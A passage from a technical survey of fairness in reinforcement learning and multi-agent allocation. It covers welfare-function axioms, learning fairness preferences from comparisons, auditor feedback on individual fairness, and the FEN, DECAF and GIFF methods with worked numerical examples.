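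The best policy can always satisfy this rule, but learning that policy under the rule can take an extremely long time. The proof uses a row of $n$ states, where going right leads to the next state and going left leads back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1. If it gives 0.5, both directions are equally good everywhere, and favouring either one would break the rule. The algorithm can't rule this out until it reaches the last state, so until then it must choose left and right with equal probability. With 21 states, getting there from the start takes 20 consecutive moves to the right, which has about a one in a million chance on each attempt. Without the rule, an algorithm could get there by always going right.

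Jabbari and colleagues consider two relaxations. Allowing the algorithm to choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one leaves the learning time exponential in the number of states. Allowing it to favour an action that is only slightly worse makes the time polynomial in the number of states, but still exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$. This term is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99, so learning takes longest for planners that give future rewards the most weight.

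They describe the rule as minimal. It forbids a firm from favouring the worse group but doesn't require it to favour the better one. A firm could hire from group A whenever A is better and choose at random whenever B is, which still disadvantages B. The rule also defines merit as value to the firm, so the applicants' own utilities don't count. These limitations strengthen the negative result, since even a weak fairness requirement can make learning much harder.

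### Axioms for a fairness measure

If a planner does want to maximise a welfare function, axioms can narrow down which one. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four for measures that rank policies by each person's expected return. Two of them, Pareto optimality and anonymity, are the monotonicity and symmetry requirements from the previous section under other names. The other two are new:

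- Continuity: if one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two matches its score. The mixture combines how often each policy takes each action in each state.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's returns under them.

They prove that if every state offers at least four actions, Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms, apart from rescaled versions that rank policies identically. The minimum violates Pareto optimality and the ratio axiom. Generalized Gini welfare violates the ratio axiom whatever its weights.

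Most of the dispute is therefore about whether to accept the ratio axiom. In the previous section, doubling person 2's units changed the policy with the highest minimum from C to B, although neither person's ratio between the two policies had changed. This is a serious flaw in using the minimum if nobody can compare units between people. But if the units are comparable, as fill rates are, the planner has good reason to reject the axiom, and without it the theorem no longer singles out Nash welfare.

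Mandal and Gan formulate the axiom in terms of expected returns, so accepting it also means choosing equal chances over equal outcomes. Under their measure, the coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) still scores higher than the sure $(0.5-\varepsilon,\ 0.5-\varepsilon)$.

They give two further results about Nash welfare. The first is that the policy that maximises it guarantees each person at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the policy that maximises the minimum, and no better guarantee is possible. With a hundred people, that is only 1 per cent. The second concerns regret, the total welfare lost while learning in an unknown environment compared with using the best policy from the start. They show that worst-case regret for Nash welfare over $H$ steps grows at least as fast as $n(H/2)^n$, while for the minimum and Gini welfare it need not grow with the number of people. This comparison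 exaggerates the difference because they define Nash welfare as a product without taking the $n$-th root. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the product can be as large as $H^n$. As a fraction of that maximum, their lower bound shrinks as people are added, so it doesn't show that learning to maximise Nash welfare takes exponentially more data to reach a given relative accuracy.

### What theory leaves to people

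Proofs can show that a set of requirements is inconsistent, that an objective is too hard to compute, or that an algorithm optimises something other than its stated goal, but not that the people affected hold a particular view of fairness. Nashed and colleagues describe fairness as an essentially contested concept, and add that relatively few researchers have tried to define it for Markov decision processes.

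The results above leave people with several decisions. They must decide whether a fair chance is enough or each outcome must be fair, and whether a later advantage makes up for an earlier loss. They must also judge whether different people's utilities are comparable, since that determines how convincing the case for Nash welfare is. Anyone who prefers a constraint must choose the groups and decide whether to equalise acceptance rates among all applicants or only qualified ones. They must also choose when to assess fairness, and poor timing can cause its own problems.

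Some of these decisions are easy to miss because they look like technical modelling. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a power plant that may have to cut off some neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. If its model divides the city into fewer, larger neighbourhoods, the plant can't make fine distinctions, and some people lose power unnecessarily. A finer model avoids this but takes more computation, so somebody has to decide how much extra computation that protection justifies. They also note that most formal definitions of fairness represent only the people a system makes decisions about. A definition for parole decisions, for instance, rarely includes the prisoner's dependants, and a welfare function gives no weight to people whose returns are missing from the vector.

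## Theory: how much data it takes to learn a fairness preference

A planner who can't settle such questions by argument can try to infer people's views from their choices. Pardeshi and colleagues calculate how many of an official's past decisions are needed to recover the welfare function behind them. They assume that the official ranks outcomes by a power mean, so the unknowns are the exponent $p$ and, if the official counts some people more than others, the weights $w_i$.

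### Narrowing down p

Policies A, B and C from the first section have returns (9, 1), (5, 4) and (4.4, 4.4). With equal weights, the preferred policy in each pair switches at a single value of $p$.

| Comparison | Switching point | Preferred above it | Preferred below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.74 | A | B |
| A or C | 0.69 | A | C |
| B or C | −2.65 | B | C |

If an official who picks B also compares A with C, choosing A puts $p$ between 0.69 and 0.74, while choosing C leaves everything from −2.65 to 0.69, including Nash welfare at $p = 0$. Repeating the questions can't narrow the range, because every official whose $p$ lies in that range gives the same answers. These officials would still disagree about other outcomes. An official with $p = 0.5$ who is offered either (9, 1) or 2 each gives the unequal outcome a score of 4 and picks it. One with $p = -2$ gives it a score of about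 1.4 and picks the equal outcome.

A planner who can choose the questions learns $p$ faster. Comparing (9, 1) with 3 each shows whether $p$ is above or below 0, and comparing it with 1.8 each shows whether $p$ is above or below −1. If the answers are consistent and every question halves the remaining range, five questions reduce its width from 3.3 to about 0.1. Past decisions are usually less useful because nobody chose them to be informative.

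### How the number of comparisons grows

Some officials may be able to score outcomes as well as compare them. A power mean gives the outcome $(x, \dots, x)$ a score of $x$, so an official's score for an unequal outcome is the return that would be just as good if everyone received it. Power means rise with $p$ whenever people's returns differ, so one exact score for an unequal outcome determines $p$ if the planner knows the weights. With equal weights, an official who gives (9, 1) a score of 3 has $p = 0$, and one who gives it a 4 has $p = 0.5$. Inexact scores require more data, but Pardeshi and colleagues show that the amount does not grow with the number of people.

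Comparisons carry less information, and the number needed depends on how flexible the family of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension. Suppose a planner asks which outcome is preferred in each of $m$ pairs, so there are $2^m$ possible patterns of answers. If the family contains a matching function for each pattern, knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the rest. The VC dimension is the largest $m$ for which such a set of pairs exists. A family with a higher VC dimension needs proportionally more data before its predictions become reliable.

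When the planner knows the weights, only $p$ can vary. Imagine raising it from minus infinity to plus infinity. With $n$ people, the preferred outcome in a pair can switch at most $2n-1$ times, or $n-1$ times if the weights are equal. Three people with equal weights can produce two switches. The outcome (1, 6, 6) beats (2, 2, 8) when $p$ is between about −0.24 and 2.08, but loses on either side of that range. With $m$ pairs there are at most $m(2n-1)$ switches, so at most $m(2n-1)+1$ patterns of answers can occur. Producing all of them would require

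$$2^m \le m(2n-1) + 1 .$$

The left side doubles with each added pair, so $m$ must stay below $2(\log_2 n + 1)$. This limit is about 10 for 18 people and 42 for a million. Pardeshi and colleagues also prove that the VC dimension is at least $\log_2 n + 1$, so the number of comparisons needed does grow as $\log n$.

If the weights are also unknown, the amount of data needed grows as $n \log n$. One reason is that unequal weights can look like inequality aversion, as in the first section. With $p = 1$ and weights of 0.41 for person 1 and 0.59 for person 2, an official scores A at 4.28, B at 4.41 and C at 4.40, and so picks B. To tell this official from one with equal weights and moderate inequality aversion, the planner can swap the two people's returns in A and B, which gives (1, 9) and (4, 5). The first official now picks (1, 9), while the second still picks the more equal outcome, (4, 5).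 A larger group has more weights to separate in this way.

These growth rates are more informative than the bounds themselves, since worst-case bounds of this kind are usually very loose. With 18 people and known weights, the bound requires about four million comparisons to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best power mean's. The guarantee covers only predictions about new comparisons from the same source as the old ones. For example, if an official's true $p$ is −2, an estimate of $p = 0.5$ correctly predicts every choice among A, B and C, but wrongly predicts that the official would choose (9, 1) over 2 each.

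### Noisy answers

People make mistakes, especially when two outcomes are almost equally good. Pardeshi and colleagues analyse two models of such errors. In the simpler model, every answer has the same probability $\rho$ of being wrong, and the number of comparisons required grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\rho)^2$. This factor is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10 per cent, 4 for 25 per cent and 25 for 40 per cent.

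The other model makes close comparisons harder. The probability that the official prefers outcome $u$ to outcome $v$ is

$$\Pr(u \succ v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau\,[\log M_p(u) - \log M_p(v)]}} ,$$

where a larger $\tau$ means more consistent answers and $\tau = 0$ means pure guessing. An official with $p = 0$ and $\tau = 10$ picks B over A about 98 per cent of the time, because the scores are 4.47 and 3. The scores of B and C are 4.47 and 4.40, so the same official picks B over C only 54 per cent of the time. This creates a problem for a planner who is searching for $p$ by repeated halving. Questions close to the official's switching point narrow the range most, but the answers to them are also the least reliable, so the planner has to ask several similar ones.

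The planner usually has to estimate $\tau$ along with $p$ and any unknown weights. The amount of data needed then grows as $n \log n$ if the weights are unknown and does not grow with $n$ if they are known. The result for known weights is not directly comparable to the $\log n$ for error-free answers, because it bounds the error in the predicted probabilities, which change smoothly with $p$, while the earlier result bounds the share of wrong predictions.

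### Fitting p and the weights

The best-fitting function can be hard to find even with enough data. A common method, gradient descent, starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the guess fits the data. This works reliably when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but this loss is not. Someone who prefers (2, 2, 8) to (1, 6, 6) has a $p$ either below −0.24 or above 2.08, and a search that starts in the wrong range has to pass through values of $p$ that fit worse to reach the other. In a six-person example from Pardeshi and colleagues, two comparisons together require a $p$ above 6, but gradient descent can get stuck between 3 and 4.

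Their algorithm therefore tries 71 fixed values of $p$, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1, and for each one runs gradient descent on the weights from $n+1$ starting points. It keeps the combination of $p$ and weights with the lowest loss. Fixing $p$ helps because each comparison then becomes a linear inequality in the weights. The combined loss can still have several local minima, but in practice the search usually found a good one. The procedure took about half an hour on one graphics processor. It can't return a $p$ below −3.5, so it can only approximate an official who cares solely about the worst-off person.

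They tested it on utility models of 18 real stakeholders in a food-rescue service, including donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. They chose $p$ themselves, drew the weights at random and used the resulting function to generate the scores and comparisons. As the sample grew, the estimated weights approached the true ones. The test measures whether the algorithm can recover a known function from noisy data, but it doesn't provide evidence about how any of the 18 people would balance equality against total utility.

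Recovering $p$ from comparisons was harder when $p$ was −1.62 than when it was 1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest this is because the loss changes less with $p$ when $p$ is negative. A welfare function with $p$ above 1 favours inequality, since its score rises when utility moves from a worse-off person to a better-off one. This applies to both 1.62 and 2.72, the value used in their test with welfare scores. The only inequality-averse function in the tests with stakeholder utilities was therefore the one whose $p$ the algorithm had most trouble recovering.

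### The assumed family and the stable respondent

These guarantees assume that the planner knows everyone's utilities, that the official's welfare function is a power mean, and that the official's view doesn't change between answers.

Learning a preference requires some assumption about the family it belongs to. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, consider outcomes with $d$ features, such as waiting-list deaths and survival after transplant. If the planner knows only that improving a feature never lowers anyone's utility, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require information that grows exponentially with $d$, even for two people. If utility is a weighted sum of the features, the minimum number of comparisons grows only as $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$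 is the permitted error. With this assumption and carefully chosen questions, their study needed about 40 comparisons per participant.

Pardeshi and colleagues argue that restricting the search to power means reduces the risk of learning a misspecified model, because plausible axioms support that family. This is reassuring only if officials actually follow the axioms. One consequence of the family is scale invariance: multiplying everyone's utility by the same number never changes the ranking. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject this on the evidence of medical triage. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but crisis guidelines direct ventilators to those most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues propose a family of welfare functions in which inequality aversion rises with overall welfare. In their simplest version,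 the welfare level $v$ is also the weight on the worst-off person:

$$v = (1-v)\,\bar u + v\,u_{\min}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{\bar u}{1 + \bar u - u_{\min}} ,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average utility and $u_{\min}$ the lowest. Suppose that the returns of the three policies, divided by ten, are two patients' chances of survival. The table shows the welfare of each policy as conditions get worse.

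| Conditions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: (90%, 10%), (50%, 40%), (44%, 44%) | 0.357 | 0.429 | **0.440** |
| All chances at 40% of normal | 0.1724 | **0.1765** | 0.1760 |
| All chances at 10% of normal | **0.0481** | 0.0448 | 0.0440 |

An official who follows this rule picks C in normal times, B in a moderate crisis and A in a severe one. A planner who fits a power mean to these decisions would infer a $p$ below −2.65 in normal times, between −2.65 and 0.74 in a moderate crisis, and above 0.74 in a severe one. Fitting a single $p$ to all the decisions gives a value that is wrong in at least some conditions, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

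A change of mind causes a similar problem, because both noise models treat unexpected answers as random errors around a fixed view. Suppose an official uses $p = 1$ for half their answers and $p = -3$ for the other half. They then rank the policies A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, so each policy wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The model fits these answers best with $\tau = 0$, which means pure guessing, even though every answer follows a definite rule.

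### Unknown utilities

The remaining assumption, that utilities are known, is the hardest to meet in practice. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that their utility models are only estimates and leave the effect of estimation errors to future work. Other researchers take the welfare function as given and ask how to learn the utilities.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show that asking many people to make one comparison each, between two options for themselves, is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to measure inequality. Suppose two towns are reconsidering how their food banks operate. In the first, half the clients want later opening hours, half want earlier ones, and nobody cares how much of the food is fresh. In the second, half want more fresh food, half want less, and nobody cares about the hours. In both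 towns, any proposal that changes both hours and fresh food splits the clients evenly, so one such comparison per client can't distinguish the towns. Yet later hours alone would help half the clients in the first town and hurt the other half, while making no difference to anyone in the second.

Asking the same person a second question solves the problem. The planner can ask about later hours with slightly more fresh food, and then about later hours with slightly less. Each person gives the same answer to both questions in the first town and opposite answers in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that, with enough people, two comparisons each are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences. One comparison each is also enough if people say whether their preference is strong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for asking people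 to pick the best of three options. This matters for training language models because the comparison data developers use typically doesn't record who gave which answer.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. Utility must be a weighted sum of an option's features, and everyone's vector of weights must have the same magnitude. The second assumption stipulates how utilities compare between people, because their comparisons of options can't show that one person cares more than another about everything. The planner also has to supply the fairness preference. One objective Ge and colleagues study is average utility minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation, and people's comparisons don't determine what $\alpha$ should be.

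### Learning utilities while allocating

A planner can also learn utilities by observing the results of each allocation. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, model a programme that distributes $k$ identical resources, such as visits by a health worker, among $n$ people in each of $T$ rounds. Each person has an unknown average benefit $\mu_i$ from a visit and gets nothing without one. The planner chooses each person's probability $q_i$ of a visit to maximise the welfare of the expected benefits $\mu_i q_i$. This is the welfare of expected returns, applied to each round. They don't use expected welfare because people without a visit have zero utility, which would make the Nash welfare of almost every realised outcome zero.

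Their algorithm, SWF-UCB, keeps a range of plausible values for each person's average benefit. In each round, it sets every benefit to the top of its range, finds the best probabilities for those values, draws the recipients and updates the ranges with the observed benefits. Because welfare never falls when someone's utility rises, these values give an upper limit on the best achievable welfare. The total welfare lost through not knowing the benefits grows as $n + \sqrt{nkT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in general. The average loss per round therefore shrinks over time, but halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

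How much the planner must learn depends on the welfare function. Suppose the planner can make one visit per round to one of two patients, whose average benefits from a visit are 0.9 and 0.3. Maximising the sum of expected benefits sends every visit to the first patient. Maximising the minimum gives the first patient a 25 per cent chance of a visit and the second a 75 per cent chance, so that both expect a benefit of 0.225. Nash welfare gives each a 50 per cent chance whatever their benefits are, so the planner has nothing to learn. In simulations with 50 people that measured welfare with power means, the loss from learning was smallest near Nash welfare. That advantage assumes that a person without a visit has a utility of exactly zero. The method also assumes that average benefits stay constant, which might not hold if patients recover.

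The same paper also covers the Kolm family of welfare functions. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes a Kolm ranking, but it can change a power mean's ranking. For example, an official with $p = 0.5$ prefers B among the three policies, but prefers A once both people have 10 more units of utility under each policy. Someone who fits a welfare function to people's answers therefore has to decide, before collecting any data, whether relative or absolute gaps matter.

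### Utilities that can't be compared

A person's choices, however many we observe, reveal how they rank policies but not the units or zero point of their utility. Changing the units doesn't affect which policy has the highest Nash welfare, but moving the zero point can. For example, adding 5 to each of person 1's returns changes the products for A, B and C to 14, 40 and 41.36, so C replaces B as the best policy.

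Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use only people's rankings of policies. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the possible policies form a geometric shape. They measure how well a policy suits a person by the share of the shape's volume that the person ranks below it. A policy is $q$-quantile fair if, for every person, at least a fraction $q$ of all policies are no better than it. They prove that a policy with a $q$ of at least $1/e$, about 37 per cent, always exists. The proof uses the policy at the shape's centre of gravity. Any flat cut through that point leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side, and such a cut separates the policies a person ranks above it from those they rank below it.

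No higher figure holds in every case. Suppose three people each dislike a different one of three actions. Taking each action a third of the time is the fairest choice, and each person prefers it to 4/9 of all policies. With more people and actions, this share falls towards $1/e$. (In the paper's own example, each person likes one action, so each prefers the equal mix to 5/9 of policies, and the limit is higher.) Because the centre of gravity does not depend on what people want, the paper's algorithm instead searches for the policy with the highest possible $q$.

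They also adapt voting rules. The Borda rule, for instance, scores each policy by adding up the share of policies that each person ranks below it. Some of these rules are hard to compute. Finding the policy that is the outright favourite of the most people is NP-hard, even if an approximate answer is enough.

In a simulation, an inspector monitored five warehouses on behalf of five people, each of whom cared about a different warehouse. The researchers put each person's penalties for accidents on an arbitrary scale. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everybody does equally well. The index was 0.02 for the quantile rule, 0.29 for a rule that helps the worst-off first and 0.44 for maximising the sum. The comparison favours the quantile rule, because the researchers rescaled everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality but gave the other two rules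 the original penalties.

Measuring volume also makes the result depend on how the planner lists the actions. Suppose person 1 wants action $a$ and person 2 wants action $b$. The quantile rule takes each action half the time. If the planner lists $b$ twice, as two actions with identical effects, the rule takes $a$ only 29 per cent of the time, because more of the volume consists of policies that mostly take $b$. To avoid comparing people's utilities, the method lets a modelling choice affect how much each person's preferences count.

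### Learning from reports of unfair treatment

All of these methods judge how well people do. A different line of research asks whether a system treats similar people similarly, and learns what counts as similar from an auditor who points out unfair decisions. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, study a decision maker, such as a lender, who sees several applicants in each round and chooses a probability $\pi_i$ of selecting each one. The decision is fair if, for every pair of applicants,

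$$|\pi_i - \pi_j| \le D(x_i, x_j),$$

where $x_i$ describes applicant $i$ and $D$ is the distance between two applicants in the auditor's judgment. The lender doesn't know $D$, and the auditor may be unable to put it into numbers. If the lender selects two applicants with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 and the auditor objects, the lender learns that their distance is less than 0.3. If the auditor doesn't object, it is at least 0.3.

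Keeping the number of objections low conflicts with earning the highest reward. To learn quickly, the lender should act as if $D$ were in the middle of the remaining possibilities, so that each objection rules out a large share of them. To earn the most, it should assume the most permissive $D$ that is still possible, but an objection may then rule out very little. Gillen and colleagues combine the two approaches. The lender's lost reward, compared with the best fair policy, then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The number of violations larger than a chosen tolerance stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $T$ and that grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks.

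These results rely on strong assumptions. The auditor must report every unfair pair and make no mistakes. The distance must be a Mahalanobis distance, in which a fixed matrix determines how much each feature and combination of features counts. The expected reward must be a weighted sum of the applicant's features. The fairness constraint, like those of Deng and colleagues, applies only within a round.

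Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, drop most of these requirements. Their auditor names one unfair pair per round, if there is one, and ignores violations below a tolerance. Similarity can take any symmetric form, even one that violates the triangle inequality, so the auditor may consider X similar to Y and Y similar to Z but X very different from Z. The method converts the problem into ordinary online classification, for which good algorithms already exist. Over $T$ rounds, both the lost accuracy and the number of rounds with a violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. If applicants come from a fixed population, the average of the policies used over time is also approximately fair to pairs of people whom the auditor never saw.

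A single auditor may be biased, and different auditors may disagree. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) uses a panel of auditors and counts a violation when at least a fraction $\gamma$ of them object to the same pair. Suppose five auditors judge the distance between two applicants to be 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the lender's probabilities for the two differ by 0.25. The three auditors whose distances are below 0.25 object. That is a violation if $\gamma$ is 0.2, which lets any member veto a decision, or 0.6, which requires a majority, but not if $\gamma$ is 1, which requires unanimity. For any given pair, the panel's judgment always matches that of one particular member, who for $\gamma = 0.6$ is the auditor with the median distance. The planner can try different values of $\gamma$ without changing the auditors' task, but someone still has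 to decide how much agreement to require.

Bechavod and Roth also drop the assumption that the lender eventually learns whether every applicant would have repaid. Lenders observe repayment only for the loans they grant, so a lender who wrongly rejects applicants who would have repaid may never discover the error. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends the approach to any rule for combining auditors' judgments under which an extra objection never cancels a violation. Over $T$ rounds, lost accuracy grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and violations as $T^{3/4}$ when the lender learns every outcome. When the lender sees only the outcomes of granted loans, the rates are $T^{2/3}$ and $T^{5/6}$. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds would produce about 1,000 violations if the lender learns every outcome and 2,150 if it sees only those of granted loans.

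Unlike the methods for learning a power mean, those of Bechavod and colleagues allow the auditor's standards to change from round to round, but their benchmark is weaker as a result. They measure lost accuracy against the best single policy that would have satisfied the auditor in every round, and the more the standards shift, the fewer policies qualify. In the extreme, only policies that treat all applicants alike may remain. One of these is to reject everybody, which never violates the constraint because the constraint depends only on how applicants are treated relative to each other, not on how well any of them do.

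## Simulations in which many agents are given a fairness measure

Finding behaviour that scores well on a fairness measure is harder when many agents learn at the same time, because each agent's best action keeps changing as the others change theirs. Researchers therefore build small simulated environments, train agents in them and measure the results. Such a simulation can show that agents can score well on a stated measure and how much total reward they lose by doing so, but not that the measure is the right one, because simulated agents have no opinions about fairness.

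### A fairness reward for each agent

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced FEN (Fair-Efficient Network), which later studies often use as a baseline. It measures unfairness by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the agents' utilities divided by their mean. An agent's utility is its average reward per step so far. No agent controls the coefficient alone, so FEN gives each agent $i$ its own "fair-efficient" reward:

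$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\varepsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|} .$$

Here $\bar u$ is the group's average utility, $c$ is the largest reward available in one step, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ prevents division by zero. The reward rises with the group's average and falls as the agent's own utility moves above or below that average. Suppose four agents share a machine that only one can use at a time. If they share it equally, each has a fair-efficient reward of 2.5. If one agent uses it 40 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each, the first agent gets a reward of about 0.36 and the others get 0.83 each, so the first would gain by giving up some of its time.

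Jiang and Lu prove that agents that maximise this reward perfectly over an unlimited period use the whole resource and share it equally. The design assumes that a single agent hardly affects the group average, which is more plausible for a thousand agents than for four.

A single policy was hard to train on this reward, so each agent has a controller and four sub-policies. The controller picks which sub-policy acts for the next 25 or 50 steps. Training rewards one sub-policy for maximising the agent's own reward. It rewards the other three for behaving differently from one another and somewhat randomly, which gives the controller alternatives to competing. Trained controllers tended to pick the self-interested sub-policy when the agent was below average and another when the agent was above it.

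Each agent also needs the value of $\bar u$. In a large system without a central computer, agents can estimate it with a "gossip" procedure. Each agent starts with its own utility as its estimate, then repeatedly moves that estimate towards those of its neighbours. If two agents with utilities of 0.4 and 0.2 have only each other as neighbours, both estimates become 0.3 after one exchange.

In the job scheduling test, four agents moved around a five-by-five grid with one resource. The table shows the share of time that the resource was in use and that the worst-off and best-off agents each held it.

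| Training objective | Resource in use | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | **96%** | 1.57 | 0% | 88% |
| Average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 5% | 46% |
| Own reward, with penalties for envy and guilt | 72% | 0.69 | 4% | 35% |
| Worst-off agent's reward | 47% | 0.30 | 7% | 16% |
| FEN without the controller | 57% | 0.22 | 10% | 18% |
| FEN | 90% | **0.17** | **18%** | 28% |

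FEN's resource use was six percentage points lower, but its division was far more equal. The worst-off agent also did better under FEN than when agents were trained directly to maximise the minimum reward. An equal division of a fully used resource would also maximise the minimum, so this result is not a reason to reject the minimum as a fairness measure. The agents trained on it failed to find that solution. Comparisons of this kind reflect how easy an objective is to learn as well as which outcomes it ranks highest.

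In the other two tests, fairness did not reduce output. Ten agents in a Pac-Man-like game grew larger and faster with every ghost they ate, so early winners tended to keep winning. Self-interested agents ate 791 ghosts in total, but some ate almost none while the most successful ate about 200. FEN agents ate 830, and each ate between 79 and 94 on average. The gossip version did about as well. Replacing the three alternative sub-policies with random movement left the total almost unchanged and lowered the worst-off agent's count from 79 to 66, so much of the benefit came from learning when to stop competing.

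In the manufacturing test, five agents made different parts of one product. FEN agents completed 48 products, while the best baseline completed 23. Each product needs a part from every agent, so the number of products equals the output of the least productive agent. This environment therefore rewards equality by construction.

### When a central allocator decides

FEN lets agents act independently. *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2026) presents DECAF, a method for systems with a central allocator. Each agent reports the estimated long-run value of its available actions, and the allocator solves an integer linear programme to find the feasible combination of actions with the highest total estimated value.

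DECAF adds fairness to the reported values. In the main experiments, the measure is the variance of what the agents have accumulated, and a drop in variance earns a reward that the method divides among them. Suppose two agents have 4 and 0, and the poorer one receives 2. The variance falls from 4 to 1, and each agent gets a fairness reward of 1.5, including the one that received nothing. Kumar and Yeoh compare three ways of training:

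- Joint training teaches one network to predict $(1-\beta)$ times utility plus $\beta$ times fairness. Changing $\beta$ requires a new network.
- Split training teaches separate networks for utility and fairness and combines their predictions when a decision is due, so an operator can change $\beta$ without retraining.
- Fair-only training keeps an existing utility model and adds a fairness network to it.

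They prove that raising $\beta$ never reduces the immediate gain in fairness when the split estimates are accurate and later steps get no weight. In their experiments, this also held approximately over longer horizons.

They tested DECAF in five environments with four to ten agents, three of them adapted from Jiang and Lu's. The baselines were FEN and SOTO, a 2021 method that trains each agent both on its own reward and on a welfare function. The amount of total reward lost to fairness varied greatly between environments. In one, four agents compete for a job over 100 steps, and every handover wastes a step. One agent can earn 100 by never leaving. Split training earned a total of 96, with 22 for the worst-off agent, so near-equality reduced the total by about 4 per cent. In another environment, the allocator earns 1 by giving a resource to agent 5 but only 0.2 by giving it to agent 1, with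 the other agents in between. Always choosing agent 5 earns 100 over the run, while equal shares earn 60, a loss that no training method can avoid because it follows from the rewards.

FEN did badly here. In the job environment with handovers, one agent kept the job and the worst-off agent got nothing. Kumar and Yeoh explain that FEN's training assumes agents carry out their own choices, but here the allocator may overrule them. Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt both baselines, FEN and SOTO, so these results show only that the two methods do not transfer easily to central allocation. They may still work in the settings they were designed for.

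Training on variance also required two adjustments. If everyone has zero, the variance is zero, so agents could learn to score perfectly by doing nothing. Kumar and Yeoh prevent this by starting each agent with a small random amount. They also reduce the weight of past rewards by 0.5 per cent per step in most environments, because otherwise actions late in a run hardly affect some fairness measures. After 200 steps, a reward counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. This discounting makes learning more stable, but old disadvantages gradually count for less, which some stakeholders might consider unfair.

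GIFF, which Kumar and Yeoh introduced in 2025, needs no extra training at all. It takes the value estimates $Q$ from an existing model and adjusts them before the allocator chooses. The adjustment has two parts. The fairness gain $\Delta F$ is the change in the fairness score if this agent's total rose by $Q$ and nobody else's changed. The correction compares this gain with the average gain if another eligible agent took the action instead. It multiplies the difference by $\Delta Q$, the amount by which the action beats the agent's worst option:

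$$Q^{\text{GIFF}} = (1-\beta)\,Q + \beta\,\big[\Delta F + \delta\,(\Delta F - \Delta F_{\text{others}})\,\Delta Q\big].$$

The correction matters for measures that rise whenever anyone gains. Suppose two agents have accumulated 10 and 2, the job is worth 1, and leaving it is worth nothing. If the measure is the logarithm of Nash welfare, the richer agent's fairness gain from keeping the job is $\ln(11/10) \approx 0.10$. Because this gain is positive, the richer agent would stay even at $\beta = 1$ without the correction. The poorer agent's fairness gain from the job would be $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$. At $\beta = 1$, the correction makes staying worth less than leaving for the richer agent once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.31.

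In the job environment with handovers, alternating at every opportunity gives a total of 50, while the best equal solution gives each agent 24, for a total of 96. Kumar and Yeoh found settings of $\beta$ and $\delta$ that came close to the best equal solution by trying a grid of values. An operator would need a reliable simulator to do the same, since the useful range of $\delta$ depends on the environment and the measure.

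GIFF has also been tested on real data, in a simulation that sent 1,000 vehicles to passenger requests recorded in Manhattan between 8 a.m. and noon. The simulation measured how much the number of trips varied between drivers, and how much the share of requests served varied between pairs of neighbourhoods. GIFF offered a better trade-off for both drivers and passengers than the basic version of Simple Incentives, a method designed for ride-hailing. A variant of Simple Incentives that ignores negative adjustments matched GIFF for passengers. But at high fairness weights it made drivers' trips more unequal than no adjustment did, so giving fairness more weight doesn't guarantee a fairer result.

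The other test assigned households to one of four homelessness services, using predicted probabilities that each household would become homeless again. Kumar and Yeoh ran it 38 times, each time grouping households by a different feature, such as race, gender or family size, and trying to equalise the groups' average probabilities. For 90 per cent of the features, GIFF could cut the Gini index by 60 per cent. Doing so raised the total predicted probability of returning to homelessness. Because each run used only one grouping, an assignment that is fair by race in this sense may be unfair by family size.

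### Trained on one measure, scored on another

Evaluating a method on the fairness measure it was trained on can make it look fairer than it is. To check for this, Kumar and Yeoh took DECAF models trained only on variance and scored them on alpha-fairness, generalized Gini welfare and the minimum. In four of the five environments, all three kinds of DECAF model beat SOTO on each of these measures, even though SOTO was trained directly on alpha-fairness or Gini welfare. In the fifth, all methods scored similarly.

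The measures disagreed about which DECAF model was best. The table gives results for four agents that must travel across a grid to reach a single job.

| Method | Variance | Worst-off agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, joint | 25.1 | 17.0 | 88.4 |
| DECAF, split | 13.4 | **18.1** | 88.6 |
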